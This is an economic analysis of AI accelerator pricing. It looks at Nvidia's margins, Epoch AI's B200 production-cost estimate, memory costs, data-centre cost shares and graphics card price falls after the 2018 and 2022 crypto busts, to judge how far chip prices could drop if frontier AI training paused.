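# AI chip vendors' margins and what a collapse in demand would do to chip prices

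## Why computation per dollar depends on the seller's margin

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Companies use them to train models and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. Most of the money spent on accelerators goes to Nvidia, which in late 2026 keeps about three quarters of its revenue after paying the direct cost of what it sells. Buyers therefore pay several times what a chip costs to make, at a time when Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

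If the leading AI companies stopped their largest training runs but kept serving their existing models, demand for accelerators would drop. Would existing chips then become much cheaper, and would that count as progress in computation per dollar? The answer matters to anyone who proposes a pause in frontier training, because if chips were cheap, everyone who still wanted computation could buy more of it, including whoever resumed training later.

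### Speed per dollar and total computation per dollar

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps a chip performs each second. FLOP/s per dollar is a chip's FLOP/s divided by its purchase price, and it measures capacity. FLOP per dollar is the total computation the chip delivers over its working life divided by what its owner spends on it. The two measures are easy to confuse. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and reported its results in FLOP/s per dollar. It compared them with a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra and had to note that the forecast used FLOP per dollar.

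An example with invented round numbers shows how they differ. A chip costs $30,000 and has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It runs for four years at half that speed, performing about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP in total. Over the four years, its owner spends $10,000 on electricity, cooling and space. Now the chip's price halves and nothing else changes.

| Measure | Price $30,000 | Price $15,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
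| FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 6.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.0 times |
| FLOP per dollar, purchase price only | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 times |
| FLOP per dollar, running costs included | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 times |

Running costs do not fall with the price of the chip, so a price cut raises computation per dollar by less when they are included. Most published series leave them out. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, counts only purchase prices. It also measures speed in 32-bit arithmetic, although AI training typically uses shorter number formats that run faster, so its figures cannot be compared directly with those from series that use other formats.

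FLOP per dollar also depends on how long a chip stays in use. If new designs came out more slowly, owners would have less reason to retire old chips. Keeping the $30,000 chip for six years instead of four, at the same yearly running cost, raises its FLOP per dollar by a third but leaves its FLOP/s per dollar unchanged.

### Price, unit cost and gross margin

Gross margin is the share of a sale left after the direct cost of making the product. With P for price, C for unit cost and m for gross margin, m = (P − C) / P, and rearranging gives

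P = C / (1 − m).

A chip that costs $7,500 to make sells for $30,000 at a 75% margin, $15,000 at a 50% margin, and $7,500 at no margin. If unit cost stays fixed while the margin moves from m₁ to m₂, the computation bought per dollar of purchase price changes by a factor of (1 − m₂) / (1 − m₁). That factor is 2 when the margin falls from 75% to 50%, and 4 when it falls from 75% to zero.

A five-point fall in margin cuts the price more when the margin is high. A fall from 75% to 70% lowers a chip's price from $30,000 to $25,000, or about 17%, while a fall from 25% to 20% lowers the same chip's price from $10,000 to $9,375, or about 6%.

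Customers' demand and existing agreements determine the price, suppliers determine much of the cost, and the margin is what remains, so the formula shouldn't be read as a rule for setting prices. A collapse in demand would affect the price first. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia states that its pricing "generally does not fluctuate with short-term changes in our costs". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the company was later absorbing higher component and manufacturing costs to honour prices it had already agreed, and expected its gross margin to dip to 71–72% for a quarter as a result.

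Prices can also fall below unit cost. The vendor has already spent the money to make an unsold chip, so it loses less by selling the chip below cost than by scrapping it.

How much of its margin a vendor could give up depends on which costs are counted in unit cost. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, includes in cost of revenue chip fabrication, assembly, packaging and testing, memory and other components, boards, tariffs, shipping, warranties and manufacturing-related labour. It also includes inventory write-downs, the losses a company records when its stock is worth less than it cost, and charges for components the company has promised to buy but no longer needs. In a slump, a vendor with unwanted stock can therefore report a lower gross margin without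 having cut its prices. In fiscal 2026 these write-downs and charges, net of later recoveries, reduced Nvidia's gross margin by 2.6 percentage points.

Out of every $100 of sales that year, Nvidia spent $28.90 on cost of revenue, $8.60 on research and development and $2.10 on selling and administration, and kept $60.40 as operating profit. Research and development, the largest expense outside cost of revenue, came to $18.5 billion and had to be paid for out of the 71.1% gross margin.

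By a crude calculation from those figures, Nvidia could have cut prices by about 60% before its operating profit reached zero, if it had sold the same quantity of everything. But after a collapse in demand, it would sell less. Suppose the quantity halves while research and administrative costs stay the same. Each unit's share of those costs then doubles, from $10.70 to $21.40 on a product that used to sell for $100, and the break-even price is about $50. If the quantity falls to a quarter, the break-even price is about $72. So a collapse in demand makes a price cut more likely but reduces how far Nvidia can cut prices without reducing research.

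A company can run at a loss for a time. Nvidia held $62.6 billion in cash and marketable securities in January 2026, enough to fund more than three years of research at that year's rate. A company can also cut its research, but then today's lower chip prices come partly from giving up improvements in later chips.

These figures are all averages for a whole company that also sells networking equipment and gaming cards. Epoch AI has estimated the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's B200 accelerator. It expects the margin on the bare chip to be higher than the margin Nvidia realises, because Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems that probably have lower margins.

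### The measured trend and the prices behind it

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) showed the same figure when the institute updated it on 5 November 2026.

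Epoch took 24 accelerators, multiplied each one's performance by the number sold in a quarter, and divided the total by what buyers spent, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured performance as peak operations per second times the number of bits in the number format, to compare chips that use different formats. The result rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200.

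The prices in this series are estimates of what buyers paid for a new accelerator, excluding the server around it. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, they are selling prices, which include the designer's margin. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch counts what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. By these estimates, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's older H100, while Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers 2.3 times. Some of that gap may reflect design, but Epoch warns that its method makes the Google and Amazon chips look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

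Epoch's method is of limited use for studying a price collapse. Epoch gives the H100 line a new price each year, falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but keeps the price of each other chip fixed across all quarters. It excludes used and rental prices. If Nvidia halved the price of a GB300 tomorrow, the series would not change until Epoch entered the new price by hand.

Earlier estimates were lower. Epoch AI found that computation per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021, or grew about 33% a year, and *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported a similar figure. Progress may have sped up, but the definitions also changed. The study of 2006 to 2021 fitted a line through individual products, while the new one weights each chip by spending. In another of its series, Epoch AI used release prices and counted one eighth of the cost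 of an eight-chip server as the price of each chip.

### A lower level of prices and a faster rate of improvement

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. If it is A today and grows at a constant yearly rate g, it will be A(1 + g)ᵗ after t years. A price cut multiplies A by some factor once but does not change g, which stays above zero year after year because of new chip designs.

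Between early 2023 and late 2025, the H100 rose from 0.80 to 1.00 on Epoch AI's scale, a gain of 25%, though Epoch used the same specifications throughout. A lower price accounts for a little over half of the gain and general inflation for the rest. The GB300, which arrived during the same period, scored 2.33, so buyers gained far more by waiting for the new design than by waiting for the H100 to get cheaper.

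Changes in Nvidia's margin explain little of the recent rise in computation per dollar. The company's gross margin fell from 75.0% in fiscal 2025 to 71.1% in fiscal 2026. If price cuts alone had caused that fall, a dollar would have bought about 16% more computation. Nvidia instead attributes the fall to its switch to selling complete data-centre systems and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock. The chips sold in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024, so most of the gain must have come from better designs.

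Halving a chip's price doubles computation per dollar, a gain that the ordinary trend takes 1.7 years to deliver at 49% a year, or 2.6 years at 30%. On the day of purchase, both kinds of gain are worth the same to the buyer. But a thinner margin moves money from the seller to the buyer, while each operation still uses the same silicon, memory and electricity. The seller can also raise the price again when demand recovers, whereas a better design remains available. A price collapse would therefore increase the computation a dollar buys but hardly improve how computation is made. How large the jump would be, and how long it would last, depends on what happens to chip designs in the meantime.

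### Shortages that do not show in the list price

In a shortage, a chip's list price can understate what the chip is worth to buyers. A vendor that holds its price steady while demand exceeds supply has to ration chips in some other way. Customers wait, the vendor chooses who gets chips first, or those who have chips resell them at a premium.

Nvidia was in this position in November 2026. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said that demand continued to exceed supply, but Tom's Hardware reported that the company was honouring the prices on existing orders and holding its new pricing until the next fiscal year. A year earlier, Nvidia (2025) had described graphics processors in the cloud as sold out, which is a statement about their availability, not their price.

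Signed orders are one reason Nvidia doesn't raise prices immediately. A more speculative reason is that it depends on a few large customers who will buy again next year. In fiscal 2026, two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue, and some of the large cloud companies that use its chips also design their own. In November, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against such chips, and Kress did not answer directly.

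Suppose a chip's list price is $30,000, the wait is nine months, and a reseller offers immediate delivery for $36,000. If demand then weakens, the wait shortens and the reseller's premium disappears. A buyer in a hurry now pays one sixth less, but the list price hasn't changed, so anyone who watched only the list price would miss the drop. A fall in the reseller's price from $36,000 to $30,000 is also little evidence of whether the vendor would charge less than $30,000.

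Supply is also slow to adjust. Nvidia reports that its manufacturing lead times, meaning its own wait for manufacturers rather than its customers' wait for chips, have at times exceeded twelve months for some products. Supply therefore cannot increase quickly in a shortage, and after a collapse in demand, chips ordered many months before could keep arriving.

### New, used and rented

Three different prices could fall after a halt to training, and different people set them.

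The vendor sets the price of a new chip, usually in negotiation with large customers and often well before delivery. The street price, which is what buyers pay, may include a discount or a reseller's premium.

Owners and brokers set the price of a used chip without needing the vendor's agreement. The price a buyer will pay depends on how much the chip can still earn and how much a new one costs.

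The rental price is the price of renting one chip for one hour. Hyperscalers and neoclouds set this price. Hyperscalers are very large general cloud companies, while neoclouds are smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips and have often borrowed to buy them. A customer can rent on demand, at a price that may change from week to week, or sign a longer contract at a fixed price.

Four years contain about 35,000 hours, so an owner who rents out the invented $30,000 chip the whole time needs $1.14 an hour to recover the purchase price and the $10,000 of running costs. If the chip cost $15,000, the owner would need $0.71 an hour. But an owner who has already paid for the chip will keep renting it out at anything above the running costs, about $0.29 an hour, because switching it off earns nothing. In a glut, the rental price can therefore fall well below the level that would justify buying a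 new chip to rent out.

The price of a used chip swings even more. With two years of life left and rent at $1.14 an hour, the chip can earn about $15,000 above its running costs, ignoring interest. If rent falls 38% to $0.71, that amount halves to $7,500.

A chip vendor may also have a stake in the rental market. By November 2026 Nvidia had $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds. Tom's Hardware describes these as deals in which Nvidia earns money from selling the hardware and also takes a share of rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum. Outside customers have had almost no way to use Google's and Amazon's accelerators except by renting them, and Epoch AI's series does not include the margin the two companies charge on rentals. Google and its partner Broadcom have only recently begun selling Google's chips to outside customers.

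## What an Nvidia B200 costs to make and what buyers pay

How far Nvidia could cut the price of a new chip depends on what the chip costs to make. Nvidia doesn't publish that figure for any single product, so outsiders have to estimate it from the cost of each part. Epoch AI has done this for the B200, which belongs to the generation before Vera Rubin. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin systems in quantity in the quarter to October 2026.

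### The parts of a B200

A B200 has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed the dies data fast enough to keep them running. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips other firms design, makes the dies and joins them to the memory in a single package. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the following breakdown, in which the logic dies are one of the cheaper parts.

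| Part | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing (remainder) | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

Epoch cannot see Nvidia's contracts, so it estimates the cost of a chip with a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, draws one value at random from each range, adds up the cost, and repeats this many times.

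Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer, the 30-centimetre silicon disc from which it cuts the dies, and that between 40% and 70% of the dies work, most likely 60%. Each die measures about 800 square millimetres, so roughly 65 fit on a wafer. A pair of good dies therefore costs about $870 if 60% work, which is close to Epoch's figure, and about $1,300 if only 40% do.

Memory is simpler. Epoch prices it at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15, so 192 gigabytes cost between $2,700 and $3,300.

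Epoch had no direct price for packaging, so it estimated the cost per chip from TSMC's revenue. It estimated how much of that revenue came from advanced packaging, how much of that came from CoWoS, the process used for Blackwell chips, and what share of CoWoS capacity went to Nvidia. Because Nvidia's packages are large and complex, Epoch allowed for Nvidia's share of CoWoS revenue to be up to 30% higher than its share of capacity. It then divided Nvidia's portion of the revenue by the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips it expected Nvidia to ship.

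When a package fails its tests, the dies and memory inside it are lost. Epoch assumes that 65% to 95% of packages pass. The dies and memory for one chip cost about $3,800, so failures add about $420 to the cost of each good chip at a 90% pass rate and about $1,700 at a 69% pass rate. Those amounts are the ends of Epoch's range for this item, and the difference between them is enough by itself to move the total cost per chip from about $5,800 to about $7,100.

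Epoch leaves out research, software, the server, the network and the building. The $6,400 is what one more finished chip module costs Nvidia.

### How the memory shortage of 2026 changed the cost

Memory, priced at about $15 per gigabyte, makes up nearly half of the estimate, and it became scarce in 2026. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), who write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, reported in May in *AI Value Capture* that memory prices had risen sixfold over the previous year. *The AI Memory Stack* (2026), a report by the investment firm Wing VC, says the price of ordinary memory rose 93–98% in a single quarter because so much factory capacity had shifted to HBM.

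Neither figure is a price for HBM, which memory makers sell under individually negotiated contracts. Nishball and colleagues also estimated what Nvidia pays for the low-power memory modules in its rack-sized systems: about $8 per gigabyte in early 2026, and possibly more than $13 by the end of the year. At the higher price, the modules would cost nearly as much per gigabyte as the $15 Epoch estimates for HBM. HBM is harder to make, so Epoch's estimate is probably too low for new orders.

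If the price of HBM doubled to $30 per gigabyte and four packages in five passed their tests, a B200 would cost about $9,900 to make. Part of the increase comes from failed packages, because the memory lost in each one would be more expensive. If the price of HBM tripled, the chip would cost about $13,500.

Memory's share of the cost was rising even before the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 for accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Uncertainty in memory costs alone gives ranges of 48–56% for early 2024 and 60–67% for late 2025, which would overlap only if the costs of other components were also far from Epoch's central estimates. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

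One reason is that newer chips carry more memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists 288 gigabytes for Nvidia's B300, 50% more than the B200. Even at the old price of $15 per gigabyte, that much memory costs about $4,300. Digital Today reported that Epoch expected memory's share to rise further in 2026 if supply tightened and prices went up.

### Price as a multiple of cost

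Epoch AI cites reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200. At a production cost of $6,400, the gross margin is 79% to 84%, or 82% at a price of $35,000. The margin on its predecessor, the H100, may have been even higher, since SemiAnalysis once put it above 85%.

The next table shows the price of a B200 at different margins, with the cost of making it fixed at $6,400. The last column compares each price with the price at an 82% margin.

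| Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost | Price of a B200 | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 5.6 | $35,600 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 4.0 | $25,600 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | $12,800 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.3 | $8,500 | 4.2 |

A fall in gross margin from 75% to 50% halves the price, and a further fall to 25% takes off only a third of what remains. Nvidia could halve the price of a B200 from $35,000 to $17,500 and still keep 63% of the new price as gross profit.

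The memory shortage makes the chip more expensive to produce, which leaves Nvidia less room to cut its price. If the chip costs $9,900 to make, its margin is 72% at $35,000 and would be 43% at half that price.

### Why Nvidia's own margin is lower

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on everything it sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Its adjusted margin was 75.0% in each of the two previous quarters. These figures barely changed while memory prices were rising, which suggests that existing contracts had so far protected Nvidia from most of the increase.

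Lower margins on the rest of the system could explain the gap between Nvidia's margin and Epoch's estimate for the bare chip. Suppose Nvidia sells a B200 for $35,000 together with $9,800 of processors, switches and other equipment that cost it $4,900. Its margin would be 82% on the chip, 50% on the other equipment and 75% on the whole sale.

The other equipment may not earn so little. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia earned about 75% on the ordinary memory it soldered onto its GB300 boards, about the same as on the rest of the system. If so, more of the gap must come from other sources, such as the warranties, tariffs and write-downs that Nvidia counts in its cost of revenue. Epoch may also have underestimated the chip's cost.

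For anyone asking how much a buyer could save, the company-wide margin is the better guide, because large buyers mostly purchase complete systems.

### Nvidia's pricing plans

In November 2026 Nvidia was planning to raise prices in the next fiscal year to offset higher costs. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not disclosed how large the increases would be or which products they would affect. On that month's earnings call, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, Kress said gross margin would bottom out at the 71–72% forecast for the quarter to January 2027, and she expected 72–73% in the year after.

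The forecasts give some idea of the size of the increases. At constant prices, a fall in margin from 74.8% to 71.5% means the cost of $100 of sales has risen 13%, from $25.20 to $28.50. If costs then stopped rising, a price increase of less than 4% would bring the margin back to 72.5%. If costs rose another 10%, prices would have to rise 14% to reach the same margin. These estimates are rough because the switch to Vera Rubin also changes what Nvidia sells.

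Nishball and colleagues argued in May that Nvidia was charging much less than it could. By their figures, a Vera Rubin system costs $38.10 per watt and a GB300 system costs $37.40, although the Vera Rubin system performs more than twice as much computation per watt. They thought Nvidia could raise the price of Vera Rubin servers by about 40% and still charge less for the same amount of computation than with the previous generation. They suggest Nvidia may be keeping prices down because it fears attention from competition regulators and doesn't want to push customers towards other chips.

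If the 40% figure is right, the amount buyers are willing to pay could fall by more than a quarter before it dropped below Nvidia's existing prices. A moderate drop in demand might then only cancel the planned price increases. But the 40% figure depends on what customers were paying to rent GB300 chips that spring, and rental prices would also fall if demand weakened.

Large customers can also get a lower effective price without a change in the list price. Nishball and colleagues found that Nvidia charges customers similar prices for accelerators but may charge a neocloud twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same network switch. In their example, a neocloud pays 94% more for networking, which raises the cost of its cluster by 10%.

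Nvidia can also give the leading AI companies a discount by investing in them. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, argue that Nvidia buys their shares instead of cutting prices because price cuts would lower its gross margin and alarm its investors. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware this way, helped by the possibility of buying Google's chips. Such an investment is a discount only if Nvidia pays more than the shares are worth, although even at a fair price the customer gets cash to spend on chips. In a slump, Nvidia could use these deals to lower its effective prices for some time before the reductions showed up in its gross margin.

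### The suppliers' margins and the memory slump of 2022–23

Most of the $6,400 consists of other companies' selling prices. The $17,000 wafer price includes TSMC's profit, and so does the packaging cost, which Epoch derived from TSMC's revenue. The price of HBM includes the profits of its makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Suppose these suppliers keep half of what Nvidia pays them as gross profit. Nvidia spends about $5,900 per chip on dies, memory and packaging, including losses from failed packages, so the suppliers' own production costs would be about $2,950. Without the suppliers' margins, the whole chip would cost about $3,500 to make, a tenth of its $35,000 price.

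Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM have been in short supply since 2023. This has put all their suppliers in a strong position to raise prices. But according to Nishball and colleagues, TSMC has raised its prices little during the AI boom, even though its most advanced factories are full, and tries to protect its profits in downturns. Its prices would therefore probably not fall very far in a slump. Memory prices, by contrast, have risen several times over and could fall a long way, as they did in the last slump.

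Demand for memory dropped sharply in 2022 and early 2023. In the quarter to 2 March 2023, Micron's revenue was $3.69 billion, nearly 53% lower than a year before, and its gross margin was −32.7% (Tom's Hardware, *Micron Loses $2.312 Billion as Demand for DRAM and 3D NAND Nosedives*, 2023). Micron (2023) told investors on its earnings call that the prices it received for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, fell by about 20% in that quarter.

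Micron's adjusted margin that quarter was −31.4% because it wrote down unsold stock that it expected to sell at a loss later. The $1.43 billion write-down took 38.7 percentage points off the margin. Without it, the margin would have been about +7%, compared with 47% a year earlier, so Micron still earned slightly more than its production costs on the memory it sold that quarter.

Micron's (2023) forecast for the next quarter is better evidence of production below full cost. The company expected to write down about another $500 million, this time on memory it had not yet made. It planned to keep its factories running even though it expected to sell some of that memory for less than it cost to make.

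Selling below cost can be the least bad choice for a company that owns its factories. Suppose a memory chip sells for $7 and costs $10 to make, of which $5 is its share of a factory the company has already built. On paper, the company loses $3 on each chip. But if it stopped production, it would lose $5 for each chip it didn't make, because it would still bear the cost of the factory. It will therefore keep producing as long as the price is above the other $5 in costs, at least until it has to replace its equipment.

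Nvidia owns no chip factories and pays TSMC for each wafer. In a slump it could stop ordering new chips rather than sell them below cost, as far as its contracts allow. But it would still have to pay for chips and components it had already bought or promised to buy, so it might sell those below cost.

Cheaper components alone would make little difference to the price of a B200. If the price of high-bandwidth memory fell from $15 to $7.50 per gigabyte, the chip would cost about $1,800 less to make, or 5% of a $35,000 price. Free memory would save about a tenth of that price. Nvidia has also signed multiyear agreements to buy memory, part of $390 billion in supply commitments, so a fall in memory prices might take years to fully lower its costs.

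The suppliers' margins would affect the price much more if Nvidia had already given up most of its own margin. At a gross margin of 25%, the same $1,800 saving would lower the price of a B200 by 28%, from $8,500 to about $6,100.

### The chip's share of a data centre

A buyer who wants computation also needs networking, power, cooling and a building, which don't get cheaper when Nvidia cuts its prices. In an online discussion of computing costs up to 2045, one participant expected a one-time fourfold gain in computation per dollar as Nvidia's margin gradually shrank. Another replied that the margin makes up only about 25% of the cost of a data centre.

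If a margin of 75% disappears entirely, the formula gives a fourfold gain. Nvidia seems to earn a margin of 82% on a bare B200, so the price could fall to a quarter and still leave a margin of 28%. For chips, a fourfold gain is therefore large but possible. Its proponent described a gradual decline over two decades, not a collapse, so the gain would come to about 7% a year.

The reply used SemiAnalysis's figures for a one-gigawatt data centre. Nvidia's chips cost about $22 billion, all the computing equipment, including the chips, costs $34 billion, and the complete site costs about $50 billion. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia keeps $16.5 billion, which is 33% of the site's cost rather than 25%. A 25% share would require a 57% margin on the chips, close to Nvidia's 60% operating margin in fiscal 2026.

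The reply's main point holds even at 33%. The table shows how the cost of a one-gigawatt site changes if Nvidia cuts its prices and nothing else gets cheaper.

| | Current prices | Nvidia's prices halved | Nvidia selling at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | $22 billion | $11 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Other computing equipment | $12 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $16 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
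| Total | $50 billion | $39 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Computation per dollar, new site | 1.0 | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Computation per dollar, equipment only | 1.0 | 1.48 | 1.94 |

Halving Nvidia's prices makes a new site 22% cheaper, so a dollar buys 1.28 times as much computation. The fourfold gain shrinks to about 1.5-fold, or 2% a year over two decades. For comparison, the performance per dollar of new accelerators has recently grown 49% a year.

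These results depend heavily on how much of the $50 billion goes to Nvidia. In a related discussion, another participant estimated that removing Nvidia's margin would save up to 62% of the cost of a large H100 site. That estimate deliberately assumed a 90% margin on the whole server. It also counted only about a tenth of the total as land, buildings and power, compared with about a third in the $50 billion figure. Keeping that estimate's costs but using a 75% margin gives a saving of about 52%.

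The $22 billion may also be too low, because it appears to cover only the accelerators. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia also earns a margin on the processors, switches, memory and cables around them. They estimate that Google's full cost of owning one of its latest accelerators is about 44% lower than the cost of owning an Nvidia GB200, even though Google pays a hefty margin to its partner Broadcom. The two designs differ, and Google's chip is about 10% slower by its specifications. Still, 44% is more than the 33% that a buyer would save in the table if Nvidia sold its chips at cost. If Nvidia's part of the site's cost were $30 billion instead of $22 billion, halving Nvidia's prices would multiply computation per dollar by 1.43.

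The gain is also larger for an owner who already has a building and only has to replace the $34 billion of equipment. For that owner, halving Nvidia's prices gives a gain of 1.48 times. Over the long run, the figure for a new site lies in between, because buildings outlast chips. Patel and colleagues give a cluster of accelerators a useful life of four to five years, while a large data-centre lease typically runs for 15 years or more. Spreading the cost of the equipment over five years and the rest over 15, without interest, gives a yearly cost of $7.9 billion at current prices and $5.7 billion with Nvidia's prices halved, a gain of 1.39 times.

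At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity used around the clock costs about $0.6 billion a year, which reduces the gain slightly, to 1.35 times.

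## Graphics cards after the cryptocurrency busts of 2018 and 2022

Nvidia might not cut its prices as far as it could. Cryptocurrency miners, a large group of its customers, quickly stopped buying its graphics cards in 2018 and again in 2022. Those cards were much cheaper and simpler than AI accelerators, but Nvidia's accounts from those years show how it reacted when demand disappeared.

### Why miners bought graphics cards and then stopped

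Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum relied on proof of work, in which computers competed to solve a puzzle by trial and error and the winners received new coins. Graphics cards suited this work because they do many simple calculations at once. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) estimated that roughly 20 million cards were mining Ethereum.

A graphics card's value to a miner depended on how much it could earn. In December 2021 an RTX 3090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, earned just under $6 a day. Its average price on eBay was $2,918, so a buyer needed about 486 days to recover the money, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), which tracked completed sales of mostly used cards. By July 2022, Tom's Hardware reported, the card's income had fallen 58% to about $2.50 a day and its price had fallen 64% to $1,057, so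 a buyer needed about 420 days.

Miners' demand for graphics cards ended in 2018 because coins lost most of their value. Mining on ordinary graphics cards stopped being profitable around mid-March, according to TechSpot (2018). In 2022 coin prices fell first, and by May Tom's Hardware judged that mining demand had effectively ended and that many miners were selling their cards. Late on 14 September, Ethereum completed the Merge, its switch to a system in which transactions are confirmed by people who lock up coins as a deposit, so it no longer needed graphics cards. Most cards could then earn less than $0.50 a day mining other coins.

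At the old ratio of price to mining income, a card earning $0.50 a day would have been worth little more than $200. But the average used RTX 3090 still sold for $834 in September 2022, because people also wanted it for games.

Neither bust shows the effect of lost mining demand alone. Miners were probably a minority of buyers. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported that miners and resellers together obtained about 25% of the newest cards in early 2021. There was also a worldwide chip shortage in 2021 and a weakening economy in 2022. Nvidia said at the time that it could not accurately measure how much of the drop in its gaming sales came from mining.

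### How far street and used prices fell

The table below uses TechSpot's typical US retail prices for new cards. The gain in FLOP/s per dollar is the earlier price divided by the later one.

| New card | List price | April 2017 | January 2018 | July 2018 | Gain since January 2018 | Gain since April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 (6 GB) | $250 | $280 | $530 | $300 | 1.8 times | 0.9 times |
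| GTX 1070 | $380 | $420 | $890 | $440 | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| GTX 1080 Ti | $700 | $755 | $1,200 | $750 | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |

A GTX 1070 bought in July 2018 provided twice as much computation per dollar as one bought that January, but no more than one bought in April 2017, because the bust had only reversed the boom's price increase.

Little of that premium had gone to Nvidia. Its gross margin was 61.9% in the quarter to January 2018, up from 59.5% the quarter before. If Nvidia had doubled its gaming prices as shops did, its margin would have risen above 70%. Retailers and resellers probably took most of the extra money, and memory makers took some, since memory prices were also rising. The GTX 1050 Ti, a cheap card with a list price of $140, cost $190 in January and still cost $190 in July, which TechSpot blamed on memory costs.

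Prices eventually fell below list. Late in 2018, TechPowerUp found the GTX 1070 Ti, which had a list price of $450, selling new for under $400. The list price was therefore at least 1.1 times the selling price.

Used cards fell further in 2022. The list prices in the next table are for new cards, and the other prices are eBay averages.

| Used card | List price when new | December 2021 | August 2022 | October 2022 | Gain since December 2021 | Gain over list price |
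|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,500 | $2,918 | $957 | $812 | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| RTX 3080 | $700 | $1,783 | $665 | $562 | 3.2 times | 1.2 times |
| RTX 3070 | $500 | $1,179 | $463 | $376 | 3.1 times | 1.3 times |

More than nine-tenths of the RTX 3080's fall in price came before September, the month of the Merge. Used prices of then-current cards fell by only about 10% that month, and Tom's Hardware noted that much of the drop followed Nvidia's presentation of its next generation. Coin prices had already fallen, and miners, who knew the switch was coming, had not waited for it.

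New cards held their prices better. In September 2022 a new RTX 3080 cost $730, slightly more than its list price, while used ones sold for $585. A new RTX 3090, however, cost $950, 37% below list. The bust therefore didn't make new mid-range cards cheaper than their original list price, but buyers willing to take a two-year-old card that might have been used mostly for mining paid 20% to 30% less than list.

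### How Nvidia responded

Nvidia first responded to the 2018 bust by selling less. In its annual report for fiscal 2019, Nvidia says it had shipped more desktop gaming chips than people wanted, and then shipped fewer than they were buying so that its partners could work through their stock. In November 2018, chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that the company had decided to go a quarter without selling any more of the mid-range chips that partners had too many of, as Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips* reported. Old cards became cheaper, but Nvidia also delayed production of several new products because of the excess stock, according to a letter from Huang that DatacenterDynamics quoted.

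Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 46%, from $1.76 billion in the quarter ending October 2018 to $954 million in the quarter ending January 2019, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results*. Nvidia put the normal level at about $1.4 billion, so the January figure was roughly a third below normal. Nvidia also reduced its outstanding orders with suppliers from $1.56 billion to $912 million.

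Huang had expected lower card prices to attract enough extra buyers to clear the stock, according to Tech Monitor. Lower prices did attract buyers, but more slowly than Nvidia had planned.

Nvidia's gaming revenue also fell later than graphics card prices. Street prices had nearly returned to normal by July 2018, but gaming revenue did not collapse until the winter. Nvidia still sold $3.62 billion of gaming products in the quarter to 1 May 2022, even though used card prices had been falling for months.

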